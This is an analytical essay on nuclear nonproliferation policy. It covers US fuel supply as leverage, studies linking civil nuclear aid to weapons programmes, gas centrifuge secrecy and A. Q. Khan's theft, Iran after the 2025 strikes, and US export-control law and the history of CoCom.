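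Brazil had less to lose because it had failed to obtain enrichment technology from the United States, and American fuel looked unreliable after the AEC stopped signing contracts in 1974. In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for two to eight reactors, worth between $2 billion and $8 billion, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. It was the first sale to cover the whole fuel cycle. A CIA report concluded that Brazil chose the Germans mainly because they were willing to provide an enrichment plant.

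The United States then tried to stop the seller, West Germany, which depended on American protection at least as much as South Korea did. But President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, did not raise the sale in their meetings with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt that year, and Kissinger decided not to use American troops in Europe as a means of pressure. They had leverage but needed West German cooperation on too many other matters to use it. President Carter pressed harder in 1977 and also failed.

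The deal delivered little. The German enrichment method worked poorly, and rising costs led Brazil to postpone the reprocessing plant indefinitely. The Ford administration persuaded the partners to accept IAEA safeguards, which covered the use of German know-how anywhere in Brazil. But controls on the German technology did not stop Brazil from later mastering enrichment in a secret parallel programme.

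The United States tried to use fuel it had already promised India as leverage. American companies had built two power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and the US government had agreed in 1963 to supply their enriched fuel. Under the 1978 Act, India could keep receiving that fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those connected to its 1974 nuclear explosion. India refused. Miller notes that the United States later waived its sanctions against India because of competing geopolitical priorities, and in 1980 Carter approved another shipment. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply, so India did not have to accept the new condition.

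The Indian government had a grievance as well as an alternative, since it was being asked to accept new conditions for fuel the United States had already agreed to sell. In Baldwin's terms, cutting off the fuel was now a punishment, but India could withstand it. Tarapur was a small part of its nuclear programme, most of which ran on natural uranium, and India had no American security guarantee to lose.

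Pakistan's case helps show how much security mattered, because Pakistan did ask for a guarantee. It sought one from the United States after India's nuclear test, along with the right to buy arms. The Ford administration lifted its arms embargo in 1975 but would not give the guarantee. The next year it offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if it would give up a French reprocessing plant, and Pakistan declined. France eventually cancelled the sale, and Pakistan turned to enrichment instead. The aircraft did not make up for the missing guarantee, and Pakistan had little faith in American promises by then because the United States had cut off its arms supplies during the 1965 war with India.

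These few cases cannot show how effective fuel would have been as a bargaining tool by itself. The United States gave South Korea and Taiwan both protection and fuel, and both governments believed they might lose both. Where the protection was missing, or Washington was unwilling to put it at risk, offering or refusing nuclear supplies did not change the outcome.

### Did civil nuclear help restrain weapons programmes or aid them?

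Political scientists have looked for a broader answer in data on many countries, and they disagree. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. This held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. Matthew Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), examined only transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs, and also linked them to the spread of weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar association in 2014 for countries that received technical help with the fuel cycle from the IAEA.

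Suppliers do not choose recipients at random. In a separate study of more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used nuclear help to strengthen their allies and to support the enemies of their enemies. Countries with powerful enemies also have their own reasons to want a bomb, so the same danger may explain part of the link between nuclear help and weapons. A country that already wanted weapons might also seek civil agreements as a first step.

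Miller tested whether countries with nuclear energy programmes were more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. He counted only power reactors, leaving out research reactors and agreements that never led to construction, and recorded whether each country started a weapons programme in each year from 1954 to 2000. The chance of starting one in a given year was 0.17 percent for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 percent for the others. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 percent for the others.

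Miller then controlled for industrial capacity, wealth, rivalries, alliances and other influences. The effect of an energy programme was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of his nine models, and the estimate was negative in seven. In the least favourable to his argument of the models with economic controls, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking a weapon in a given year by 40 percent, while having the necessary industry multiplied those odds by about seven.

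The percentages imply only about 15 weapons programme starts in roughly 6,200 country-years, four of them in countries with a power reactor built or under construction. Miller acknowledges that such rare events limit the statistical power of his tests. One of the four is Iran, where reactor construction had stopped by the time the weapons programme began, and dropping it weakens the only result that came close to supporting the opposite view. The data are stronger evidence against a very large effect than for no effect.

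Miller's results for countries that already wanted weapons are just as fragile. Of the nine countries that sought a bomb while they had an energy programme, four obtained one, compared with three of the eight that had no such programme. Counting North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, as having an energy programme changes the success rates from 44 and 38 percent to 50 and 29 percent. India is counted among the successful countries with energy programmes, but the plutonium for its 1974 explosion came from the CIRUS research reactor, which his definition of an energy programme excludes.

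Miller argues that the link is weak because an energy programme makes a weapons programme easier to build but harder to hide and more expensive to continue. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated progress in 15 percent of the assessments of countries with energy programmes and 52 percent of the others. But they overestimated progress more often in countries with energy programmes, so they were not significantly more accurate about them. Among countries seeking weapons, those with an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years studied, compared with 9 percent for those without one.

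This evidence supports the idea that energy programmes attract pressure, but it is weaker support for the idea that dependence on fuel makes the pressure work. For that, Miller relies on Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, and he concedes that these are easy cases because all four were allies or friends of the United States. The disagreement with Fuhrmann is therefore narrower than it looks. The same country can gain skills from training and research reactors that it keeps when the supplier leaves, and still be exposed for as long as it runs a power station that needs imported fuel.

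### Russia as the dominant seller

The United States has since become a buyer itself. In 1991 it imported 17 times as much Soviet uranium, natural and enriched, as it had five years earlier, according to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1992). That November, American miners filed a complaint about unfairly low prices, and the case largely closed the market to ordinary commercial sales of Russian enrichment. USEC still imported and resold uranium from Russian weapons, and American utilities grew used to it. *The U.S. nuclear fuel Gordian knot* (Wald, 2023) describes how, by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the West depended on the Soviet Union's successors for a supply that had become uncertain.

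The Al Habtoor Research Centre puts the share of Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, at 44 percent of world enrichment capacity, or about 27.1 million SWU a year. Four companies together control about 95 percent. Rosatom's share is smaller than the United States' share was in 1981, and customers can still turn to other sellers. But spare capacity, which made switching easy in 1981, matters as much as market share, because a buyer can leave a dominant supplier quickly only if another supplier has fuel to sell.

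Enrichment capacity takes years to build. In the 1970s American officials expected a new plant of the older type to take about eight years and a block of centrifuges about five. When Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, it let the government grant waivers until the start of 2028 so that utilities without another source could keep buying. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting its own sales to the United States. Each government was restricting the trade to withhold what the other gained from it, but both also stood to lose, because American utilities needed the fuel and Russia earned money from it.

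## Gas centrifuge know-how: open research, classification and theft

A country that depends on foreign nuclear fuel can end that dependence by enriching its own uranium. Until the 1960s, only the largest powers could afford to try. The American plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and consumes enormous amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium far more cheaply, whether for reactors or bombs.

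The historian William Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, used declassified documents to trace how American officials came to fear the gas centrifuge. In 1960 analysts at Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory for the AEC, estimated that a small weapons plant using centrifuges would fit in a modest building and need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for diffusion. A year later the Oak Ridge chemist A. E. Cameron studied how inspectors might enforce a ban on making bomb material, and rated their chances of finding a hidden centrifuge plant as "very poor". A government that wanted to stop such a plant would therefore have to control the know-how and equipment before anyone built it.

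### Why officials guarded the material more than the design

A country also needs a bomb design, which turned out to be a weaker barrier. Between 1964 and 1967 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory asked three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from published sources. They needed about three person-years of work, spread over two and a half years, and the laboratory's experts judged their design credible.

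The physicists had technical support from the laboratory and did not have to build anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about manufacturing, where MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge applies most strongly. It also gave them no uranium or plutonium, which Union Carbide's analysts thought would take even an advanced industrial country about five years to produce.

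Few American nuclear secrets were shared with a smaller group than centrifuge technology was. By the end of 1966, about half a million Americans had held clearances for nuclear weapons information and 20,000 for gaseous diffusion, but no more than about 600 for centrifuges. The comparison is rough because the weapons figure covers many kinds of work.

### From a refused sale to a secrecy understanding

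The first time American officials blocked a centrifuge sale, they had not yet studied the danger. In 1954 Brazil's National Research Council secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for Germany's wartime nuclear project. Brazil also openly asked the Allied authorities, who still occupied West Germany, to let a German firm build three laboratory centrifuges for it. Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who led the effort, assured the American High Commissioner, James Conant, that Brazil did not intend to make a bomb.

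The German centrifuges Brazil was trying to buy would have needed many years to produce enough material for one bomb. But the State Department called the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and in November 1954 an Allied board rejected it under occupation law. The United States did not want Brazil to learn how it had voted. West Germany became sovereign the following year, and by 1959 Brazil was running the machines, after a delay of about five years.

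Meanwhile, a better design had come out of the Soviet Union. The Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe, whom Soviet forces had captured in the war, had helped to stop centrifuges from breaking down, the problem that had led the Manhattan Project to abandon them. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes how the AEC brought him to Washington for a briefing in 1957 and recruited him the next year to repeat the work at the University of Virginia.

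Zippe worked there until 1960 on an unclassified project. He had to leave when the AEC decided to classify the subject, because a foreigner could not work on it. His final report, dated July 1960, was unclassified and went to readers in several countries. Mahdi Obeidi, who later directed Iraq's centrifuge programme, has said he got his copy from an Italian on the distribution list.

Zippe's results alarmed the AEC. In February 1960 its research director told officials from the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense Departments that about 20 countries could build a plant that made enough material for ten weapons a year. Later that month Union Carbide's analysts estimated that highly industrial countries such as West Germany or Sweden would need about 5 years, intermediate ones such as Israel or Brazil about 6.5, and non-industrial ones such as Cuba or Egypt about 8, though the last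 group would need help from an advanced country.

These forecasts concerned a technology that nobody had yet shown to work at scale. A weapons plant would need a great many connected centrifuges, and the analysts knew of no one who had run even two connected together. But Union Carbide then set up a team of no more than 15 people to try connecting them, and the team had a group of connected machines running within 15 months, according to Kemp's history of the programme, which the National Security Archive cites. The team had American money and Zippe's results to start from, so a team in Cairo could not have expected to match it.

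Classifying American work would achieve little while the Germans and Dutch carried on theirs in the open. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, wanted them to classify their work too, but several of his officials saw problems. Arthur Hartman, who handled European affairs, warned that secret research would make West Germany's neighbours suspect a weapons programme. German industry might also see the proposal as an attempt to protect the American monopoly on reactor fuel.

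John McCone, the AEC's chairman, reported that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge openly. He thought controls would hold only "for a while", and he suggested flooding the market with cheap American reactor fuel so that others would have less reason to develop enrichment. The fuel was an inducement for countries that wanted electricity, but he did not explain how it would dissuade a government that wanted a bomb.

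In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London. The Germans surprised the team by being willing to classify new work, but German law would not let them do so if the British or Dutch left the same information open. The British, who had already classified their own research, pointed out that a country could probably use published information to build an inefficient plant for making bomb material. The Americans accepted this, but took hope from a remark by Jaap Kistemaker, by then head of the Dutch project, that the Germans had published much of their theory but not the practical know-how.

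Someone leaked the talks to a trade magazine, and that October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper route to the bomb. The effort to keep the centrifuge secret had publicized it around the world. Two days later, the West German government confirmed its decision to classify centrifuge work and said that the Americans had suggested it. The Dutch followed early in 1961. Officials later called the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement", since the four governments never put it in a treaty, and the Germans resisted later American attempts to formalize it.

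At a closed congressional hearing in August 1960, McCone said that a country like Switzerland could develop centrifuges if it chose. He said that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, but that "it is worth trying". Charles Sullivan of the State Department explained that the aim was to classify further developments, and no one proposed recalling what Groth and Zippe had published.

Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked at the same hearing whether Brazil was incapable of copying something it had bought. Charles Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, replied that Brazil could not do so because it lacked the knowledge. He was relying on the importance of tacit knowledge, and his answer held for a long time. Brazil's president did not announce that the country had enriched uranium until 1987, almost thirty years after the German machines arrived. But Brazil made no serious effort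 for much of that time, so the gap is a poor measure of how hard copying was.

West Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States never had exclusive control of centrifuge technology. The Soviet Union, which was not part of their understanding, had industrial centrifuges and had already passed the technology to China when Marshall named China as his main worry, though nobody at the hearing knew this. But countries that could not turn to Moscow had only these four to turn to, and from 1961 all four kept new work secret.

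### Khan's theft and his supply network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, broke that secrecy. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the European nuclear fuel company. He copied centrifuge designs from Urenco's plant at Almelo and took them to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, after India's 1974 nuclear explosion had made his government anxious for a bomb of its own. Burr notes that this was hardly fifteen years after the secrecy understanding.

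Besides the designs, Khan's organisation needed precision equipment that Pakistani industry could not make. It set up secret networks to buy this equipment abroad, often as goods with ordinary civilian uses, and used it to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies made only half-hearted efforts to slow the purchases because of Cold War priorities. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help there.

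In the 1980s Khan became a supplier. His network sold Iran equipment and design information. These were of poor quality at first, but in the late 1990s the network sold Iran equipment and designs for more advanced machines. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Unlike Washington in the 1950s, Khan did not ask his customers to accept inspections. Governments that could pay were able to buy from an independent source, which the four governments had tried to prevent.

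Khan's network depended on a small group of people, so it was easier to stop than the spread of a published idea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, but Iran and North Korea already had the centrifuge technology he had sold them.

### Could most states have done it alone?

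In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues that Khan's theft of centrifuge technology contributed less to its spread than the usual account holds. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with previously secret American and British assessments. He concluded that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or imports that export controls could stop.

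Kemp argues that the technology a bomb requires has a ceiling, as in the invented example of the two machines. A uranium bomb needs no better material today than it did in 1945. In his words, "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static", while most countries' industrial skills have kept growing. Suppliers can keep improving their centrifuges and withhold the best ones, but a basic centrifuge is still good enough for a small arsenal. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

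Counts of unaided programmes vary slightly. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, summarized the article as showing that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Both figures are about two thirds of the sample.

Kemp's examples of states that developed centrifuges independently include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries and never built weapons. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as the main countries of concern and argues that they couldn't make centrifuges themselves, so they relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Both claims can be true, because the states that succeeded alone were mostly not the ones that governments feared.

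Kemp can reply that a government in a hurry will accept a finished design even if its engineers could have produced their own in a few more years. He argues that Iran might have made faster progress with a simpler design than the one it got from A. Q. Khan, whereas the Pakistani historian Feroz Khan thinks the purchases gave Iran a head start. None of the best-known weapons programmes offers a clear test, which would be a poor country building centrifuges entirely alone. The claim that most developing countries could do so therefore rests on how few people and tools the successful programmes needed, which is weaker evidence than a record of such countries doing it.

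Libya is the strongest evidence that access to designs and parts is not decisive. It bought from Khan on a large scale but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Those who stress tacit knowledge would expect this, because Libya had few engineers who could turn the parts into a running plant. Kemp blames Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions, and he treats Iraq as a possible second example. He says a state must know how to run a research programme, which remains difficult even when the machinery is easy to master.

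That concession narrows the disagreement. Kemp accepts that export controls make it harder to build better centrifuges, and that they add to the difficulties of a badly organized state by forcing it to develop and troubleshoot its own machines. He does not want to abolish them. His critics cannot treat the controls as a barrier to a well-run programme in a country with ordinary industry. The two sides still disagree about how many of the states that might want a bomb are organized well enough to run such a programme.

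Controls on the best method can also push a state to an older one. Oak Ridge chemists writing about hidden plants in 1961 dismissed electromagnetic separation, the method used in Lawrence's calutron, as too inefficient to be a serious danger. Iraq nevertheless chose it as its main route in the 1980s and early 1990s. The method was a bad choice commercially, but a government that wants one bomb may not care much about cost.

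Kemp concludes that governments should address the reasons states want weapons, such as insecurity and prestige. Most countries that developed centrifuges have stopped short of a bomb, and he thinks this is most likely because they valued their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation. Jenkins adds that only nine states are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the NPT, and that all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon. This fits the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, where protection mattered more than fuel. However, Jenkins's count favors his argument because it would miss any treaty member that hid its work successfully.

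### How many years secrecy bought

Union Carbide's analysts repeated their study in 1964, with separate estimates for countries that did and did not know about American work. The National Security Archive published the results from a summary that the AEC sent to the White House. The difference between the two estimates is the best contemporary measure of the value of secrecy.

| Type of country, with the analysts' examples | Estimate in 1960 | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with it | Delay from secrecy |
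|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Intermediate (Brazil, Israel) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| Non-industrial (Egypt; Pakistan in 1964) | 8 years, with help | Not possible alone | 9 years, with advisers and imports | No figure |

For industrial countries, the delay was therefore two or three years from whenever they started. It was probably shorter for anyone who had Zippe's report, because the table assumes a country starts with no knowledge of American work. Few of these countries wanted a bomb, so the delay did little for non-proliferation.

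Non-industrial countries had more to lose from secrecy. In 1964 the analysts judged that Pakistan was among the countries that could not develop centrifuges alone. Khan later supplied two of the three things they thought it would need, knowledge and imported equipment. Pakistan's weapons effort began in 1972. If centrifuges had been on open sale, as they were in West Germany before 1960, Pakistan would have had bomb material by about 1981, based on the analysts' estimate of nine years. It appears to have reached that point in the first half of the 1980s. By this rough estimate, secrecy delayed Pakistan by a few years at most, because theft shortened the delay.

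A larger estimate is possible. If Khan had never worked in the Netherlands, Pakistan would have had to wait for its own industry to catch up, which by Kemp's dating might have taken until the late 1980s. Libya would have had no seller. But Libya never managed to run the centrifuges it bought, so it would hardly have managed to invent them. Secrecy and Libya's own technical weakness both held it back, and no one can separate their effects.

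The four Western governments began keeping new research secret among themselves in 1960 and 1961, but the Soviet Union had been an independent source for China before that. Khan became one for other countries in the 1980s, at about the time when, by Kemp's account, most states became able to build a basic machine without a seller. The suppliers never relaxed their rule, and Burr wrote in 2015 that the 1960 understanding was still in effect. It is still useful because it protects the better machines, which would let a state enrich uranium faster or in a smaller plant.

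### Iran after the strikes

Governments could still negotiate limits on centrifuge use after the know-how had spread, as they did with Iran. Iran bought from Khan's network in the 1980s and 1990s, and its programme remained largely secret until 2002. Under a 2015 agreement, it accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. During the negotiations, Jenkins had asked whether cutting the number of centrifuges was worth insisting on if Iran could always build more. It was, because a country with fewer machines needs longer to make bomb material, which gives other governments more time to react. Suppliers could no longer impose that delay by withholding designs.

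The agreement has since collapsed. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agreement had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, and a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. Iran denies that it wants a bomb.

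The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, with one possible exception. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex. Cameron's 1961 warning concerned undeclared plants. Iran had declared this one, but in November 2026 the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material.

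They also cannot account for the enriched uranium. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in March 2026 that his agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in the Isfahan tunnels. A new war had begun on 28 February, and its strikes hit nuclear sites again. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have not returned to any of the bombed sites. That month the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, for breaching its non-proliferation obligations (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

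There is some evidence that the strikes have held production back. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Without inspectors on the ground, he could say this only about sites the agency already knew about.

Bombing could not remove what Iran's engineers had learned. By early 2025, Iran had declared more centrifuges of its newer models than of the original type, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* describes the expertise behind them as knowledge "that cannot be reversed". Iran no longer needs a foreign designer to start again, though it would still need equipment, time and a site for a plant. Any uranium enriched to 60 percent that it may have kept would shorten the work, because most of the effort of enriching to weapons grade comes before that level.

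Other governments therefore have little centrifuge know-how left to withhold from Iran, so they have to bargain with sanctions, security and the threat of more strikes. Iran is withholding access to its damaged sites, and its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November 2026 that inspectors could not enter them until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

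## The foreign availability test in US law and the end of CoCom

In 1977 Congress required a procedure for deciding whether controls on exports with both civilian and military uses still worked, which the governments that kept centrifuge research secret had never set up for their secrecy. Under the foreign availability test, the government must drop a national security control when the restricted country can get a comparable product elsewhere, unless the President objects. The United States imposed most of these controls jointly with its allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, so the test and the committee depended on each other.

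### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies founded CoCom in 1949 to coordinate their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. It had an office in Paris but no treaty, and each member wrote the agreed controls into its own law. By the 1980s its members included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

American leverage over the allies helped hold CoCom together at first. The United States was the only source of many advanced products and was paying to rebuild Western Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to cut off economic aid to any country that would not help control strategic exports (Wallerstein and Snyder, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*). That threat became less effective as the allies recovered and began to make advanced products themselves.

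*The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study, describes how CoCom's members decided what to control. They listed an item only if all of them agreed. An item could qualify because it was designed for weapons, because it contained unique know-how that would help in making them, or because the Soviet bloc lacked it and was unlikely to make up the deficiency within a reasonable time. Under the last criterion, a control was useful only until the bloc found a substitute.

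The more advanced a listed item was, the more consent a member needed to sell it to the Soviet bloc. For the most advanced items, every other member had to approve an exception. For items just below that level, members looked favourably on requests that met certain conditions. For some products a government only had to notify the others 30 days before shipment, and for the least sensitive it could decide alone and report its sales each month.

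The members also treated some buyers more strictly than others. They stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union after its troops entered Afghanistan in 1979. At the end of 1985 they let each government decide on its own whether to approve sales to China of certain equipment in 27 categories.

CoCom's members disagreed most about the length of the control list. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan had argued for years that the list would be more credible and easier to enforce if it left out widely available goods. They also objected that the United States claimed authority over American parts and technology after these had left the country. None of the five claimed such authority over its own civilian goods, and Canada, Britain and France passed laws to protect themselves from the American claims.

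### From a duty to explain to a duty to decontrol

Until 1969, American officials could control an export without considering whether anyone else sold it. In the Export Administration Act of that year, Congress required them to justify controls on products that potential enemies could get outside the United States, but they could still keep the controls. President Nixon blocked several attempts by the Commerce Department to shorten the list of controlled exports to the Soviet bloc because he wanted better Soviet behaviour on other issues in return.

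In 1977, the U.S. Congress turned the duty to explain into a test. The President could no longer restrict goods on national security grounds if they were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless he had evidence that lifting the control would harm national security. If he kept the control, he had to start negotiating with the supplying governments to end that availability.

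The 1979 act required Commerce to review its control list for foreign availability at least every three years. Congress also adopted the Defense Science Board's advice to concentrate on know-how and key manufacturing equipment. In 1985 Congress made the review annual and required Commerce to evaluate claims of foreign availability from licence applicants. It also gave Commerce 90 days to answer such claims from its technical advisory committees, which were panels of industry and government experts.

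Allan Mendelowitz (1987) of GAO, in *The Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act*, told a House subcommittee that Congress had passed the 1985 amendments to reduce the number of controlled products, and that this had not happened. He said few companies had used the test because their main concern was trade with friendly countries. Of 114,585 export licence applications in fiscal year 1986, 102,241 were for the non-communist world and 3,867 were for the Soviet bloc. Companies had to apply for licences to sell to customers in Western Europe and Japan mainly because the goods might be resold to the Soviet Union.

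### The test step by step

The Commerce Department's licensing office runs the test under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which were still in force in June 2026. Anyone, including a trade association, can submit evidence and ask for a control to be removed. A company that has been refused a licence has 90 days to claim that the buyer can get the item elsewhere. A technical advisory committee can also make a claim, and the Secretary of Commerce can start an assessment without waiting for a claim. The test covers only national security controls, and it excludes encryption products that moved to Commerce's control in 1996.

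The Secretary must then find that the foreign product meets all four criteria.

| Criterion | What Commerce must find | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, trade-fair displays |
| Foreign source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Lists of components and where they come from |
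| Sufficient quantity | For a controlled country, there is enough to meet its military needs, so American exports would add little | Serial production, spare factory capacity, signs that the country is not trying to buy the item in the West |
| Comparable quality | The item fits the control list's description and is similar in function, technical approach, performance, upkeep and service life | Samples, manuals, users' statements, laboratory comparisons |

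Most of the "controlled countries" are communist or formerly communist states. For exports to other countries, Commerce normally ignores a foreign product if the supplier country's government requires a similar licence in cooperation with the United States.

The quality criterion is stricter than the purpose of an export control requires. A foreign product that is slower or breaks down more often can fail the criterion and still be good enough for its military use, as a basic centrifuge is for making bomb material. An exporter can therefore lose a claim even though the buyer already has what it needs.

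Once Commerce begins assessing a claim, the Secretary has four months to decide and another month to announce the result. If the finding is positive, Commerce removes the licence requirement from the item and from similar, less advanced ones. If the claim concerned a refused licence, the Secretary approves only the goods and quantities in that application, unless the sale itself would defeat the control. Before removing a control on exports to a controlled country, Commerce must also seek the agreement of the other governments that apply it.

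The President can override the finding on national security grounds. The override lasts six months, during which American officials must negotiate with the governments whose companies supply the item. The President can extend it by up to 12 months by certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing. If the foreign supply continues after that, Commerce must remove the control. A claimant can appeal a negative finding but not an override. Congress later used a similar comparison with foreign suppliers to limit the detail in American companies' satellite images of Israel.

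### What the auditors found in 1988

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), Commerce had started 35 formal assessments of foreign availability by July 1987 and finished nine. Two ended in decontrol because of foreign availability. In three others, Commerce decided that the existing rules did not require a licence anyway, and in the remaining four it found no foreign availability.

The nine finished cases were meant to take 90 days each but took 16 months on average, with a median of 12 months and a maximum of 28. One of the 26 cases still open had been running for 47 months. Commerce objected, correctly, that Congress had set the 90-day limit only for claims from advisory committees. But Commerce had adopted the same limit for other claims in its own regulations, and it had also missed the deadline on the committees' claims.

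GAO gave two reasons for the delays. Commerce's analysts needed details of foreign products that only the manufacturer and the Soviet buyer were likely to have, and neither had a reason to share them. Commerce also had to consult the Defense Department and was reluctant to publish a finding that Defense opposed. Defense often disputed positive findings but had never disputed a negative one. GAO checked two of the disputed cases and judged Defense's evidence "generally inconclusive", but it did not judge whether Commerce's findings were correct.

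Commerce worked much faster on informal reviews, which did not oblige it to act on the results. These reviews estimated the likelihood of foreign availability for use in revising the control list. By February 1987 it had finished 33 of them in an average of three months, according to Mendelowitz, and 21 had found foreign availability. The reviews needed less proof than a formal finding, which explains some of the difference in speed, but they also did not require Commerce to win an argument with Defense.

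The first control Commerce lifted under the test was on automatic wafer saws, which cut finished silicon wafers into chips. Commerce began its study in September 1984 and sent Defense a preliminary positive finding in June 1985. Defense took more than seven months to reply, and disagreed. Commerce published its finding on 8 July 1986, and six days later it ended the licence requirement for sales to non-communist countries.

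Sales to the Soviet bloc needed CoCom's consent. Commerce and Defense spent two months agreeing on instructions for the American delegation in Paris, and the decontrol took effect on 18 March 1987. The whole process took 30 months, about six of them at CoCom.

In four other cases, Defense asked the President to override a positive finding. By the time of the audit he had declined three of these requests, which covered precision grinding machines, machines that attach wires to chips, and 16-bit microcomputers. CoCom then decontrolled the microcomputers in October 1987 during a wider review of its computer controls, which it had to revise repeatedly as computers improved. Commerce had still not published its own finding, so for these computers the ordinary revision of the list was quicker than the procedure Congress had designed to speed up decontrol.

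### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the shorter list

In early 1987, opponents of strict export controls seemed to be winning. The National Academies study had just estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. It also found that about 40 percent of American manufactured exports that year had needed an individual or bulk licence.

Two months later, newspapers reported that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could cut along nine axes. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms manufacturer, had supplied the controllers. American officials said the machines let the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the affair ended any serious prospect of looser controls under President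 Reagan.

The affair exposed a weakness in CoCom, which had no inspectors and depended on Japan and Norway to police their own companies. But it also suggests that the control was worth having, since the Soviet Union would hardly have needed a secret deal if it could have made such machines itself or bought them openly. The Commerce Department reasons similarly when it counts a country's lack of interest in buying Western goods as evidence that the country has enough of its own.

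The members shortened the list substantially only after the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. In June 1990 they agreed to replace it with a much smaller "core list", which took effect in September 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December. The members kept CoCom going for another two years while they discussed a successor, then dissolved it on 31 March 1994 (Bureau of Export Administration, 1994).

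### Why CoCom ended

The spread of technology is one possible explanation for the end of CoCom. In 1949 its members were nearly the only suppliers of the products they controlled, but by the mid-1980s a substantial number of controlled products were becoming available from countries outside the group. Mendelowitz reported that the Defense Department was studying Australia, Israel, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. The department's preliminary finding was that these countries matched or exceeded CoCom's control levels in a number of critical technologies. The control list covered so many products that there is no single date when good enough substitutes became available.

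But not all of those countries sold freely, since Australia, Sweden and Switzerland had arrangements with Washington to cooperate on export controls. Commerce's finding of foreign availability in 21 of 33 informal reviews is weak evidence about the rest of the list, because officials had reason to review the products most likely to be available abroad.

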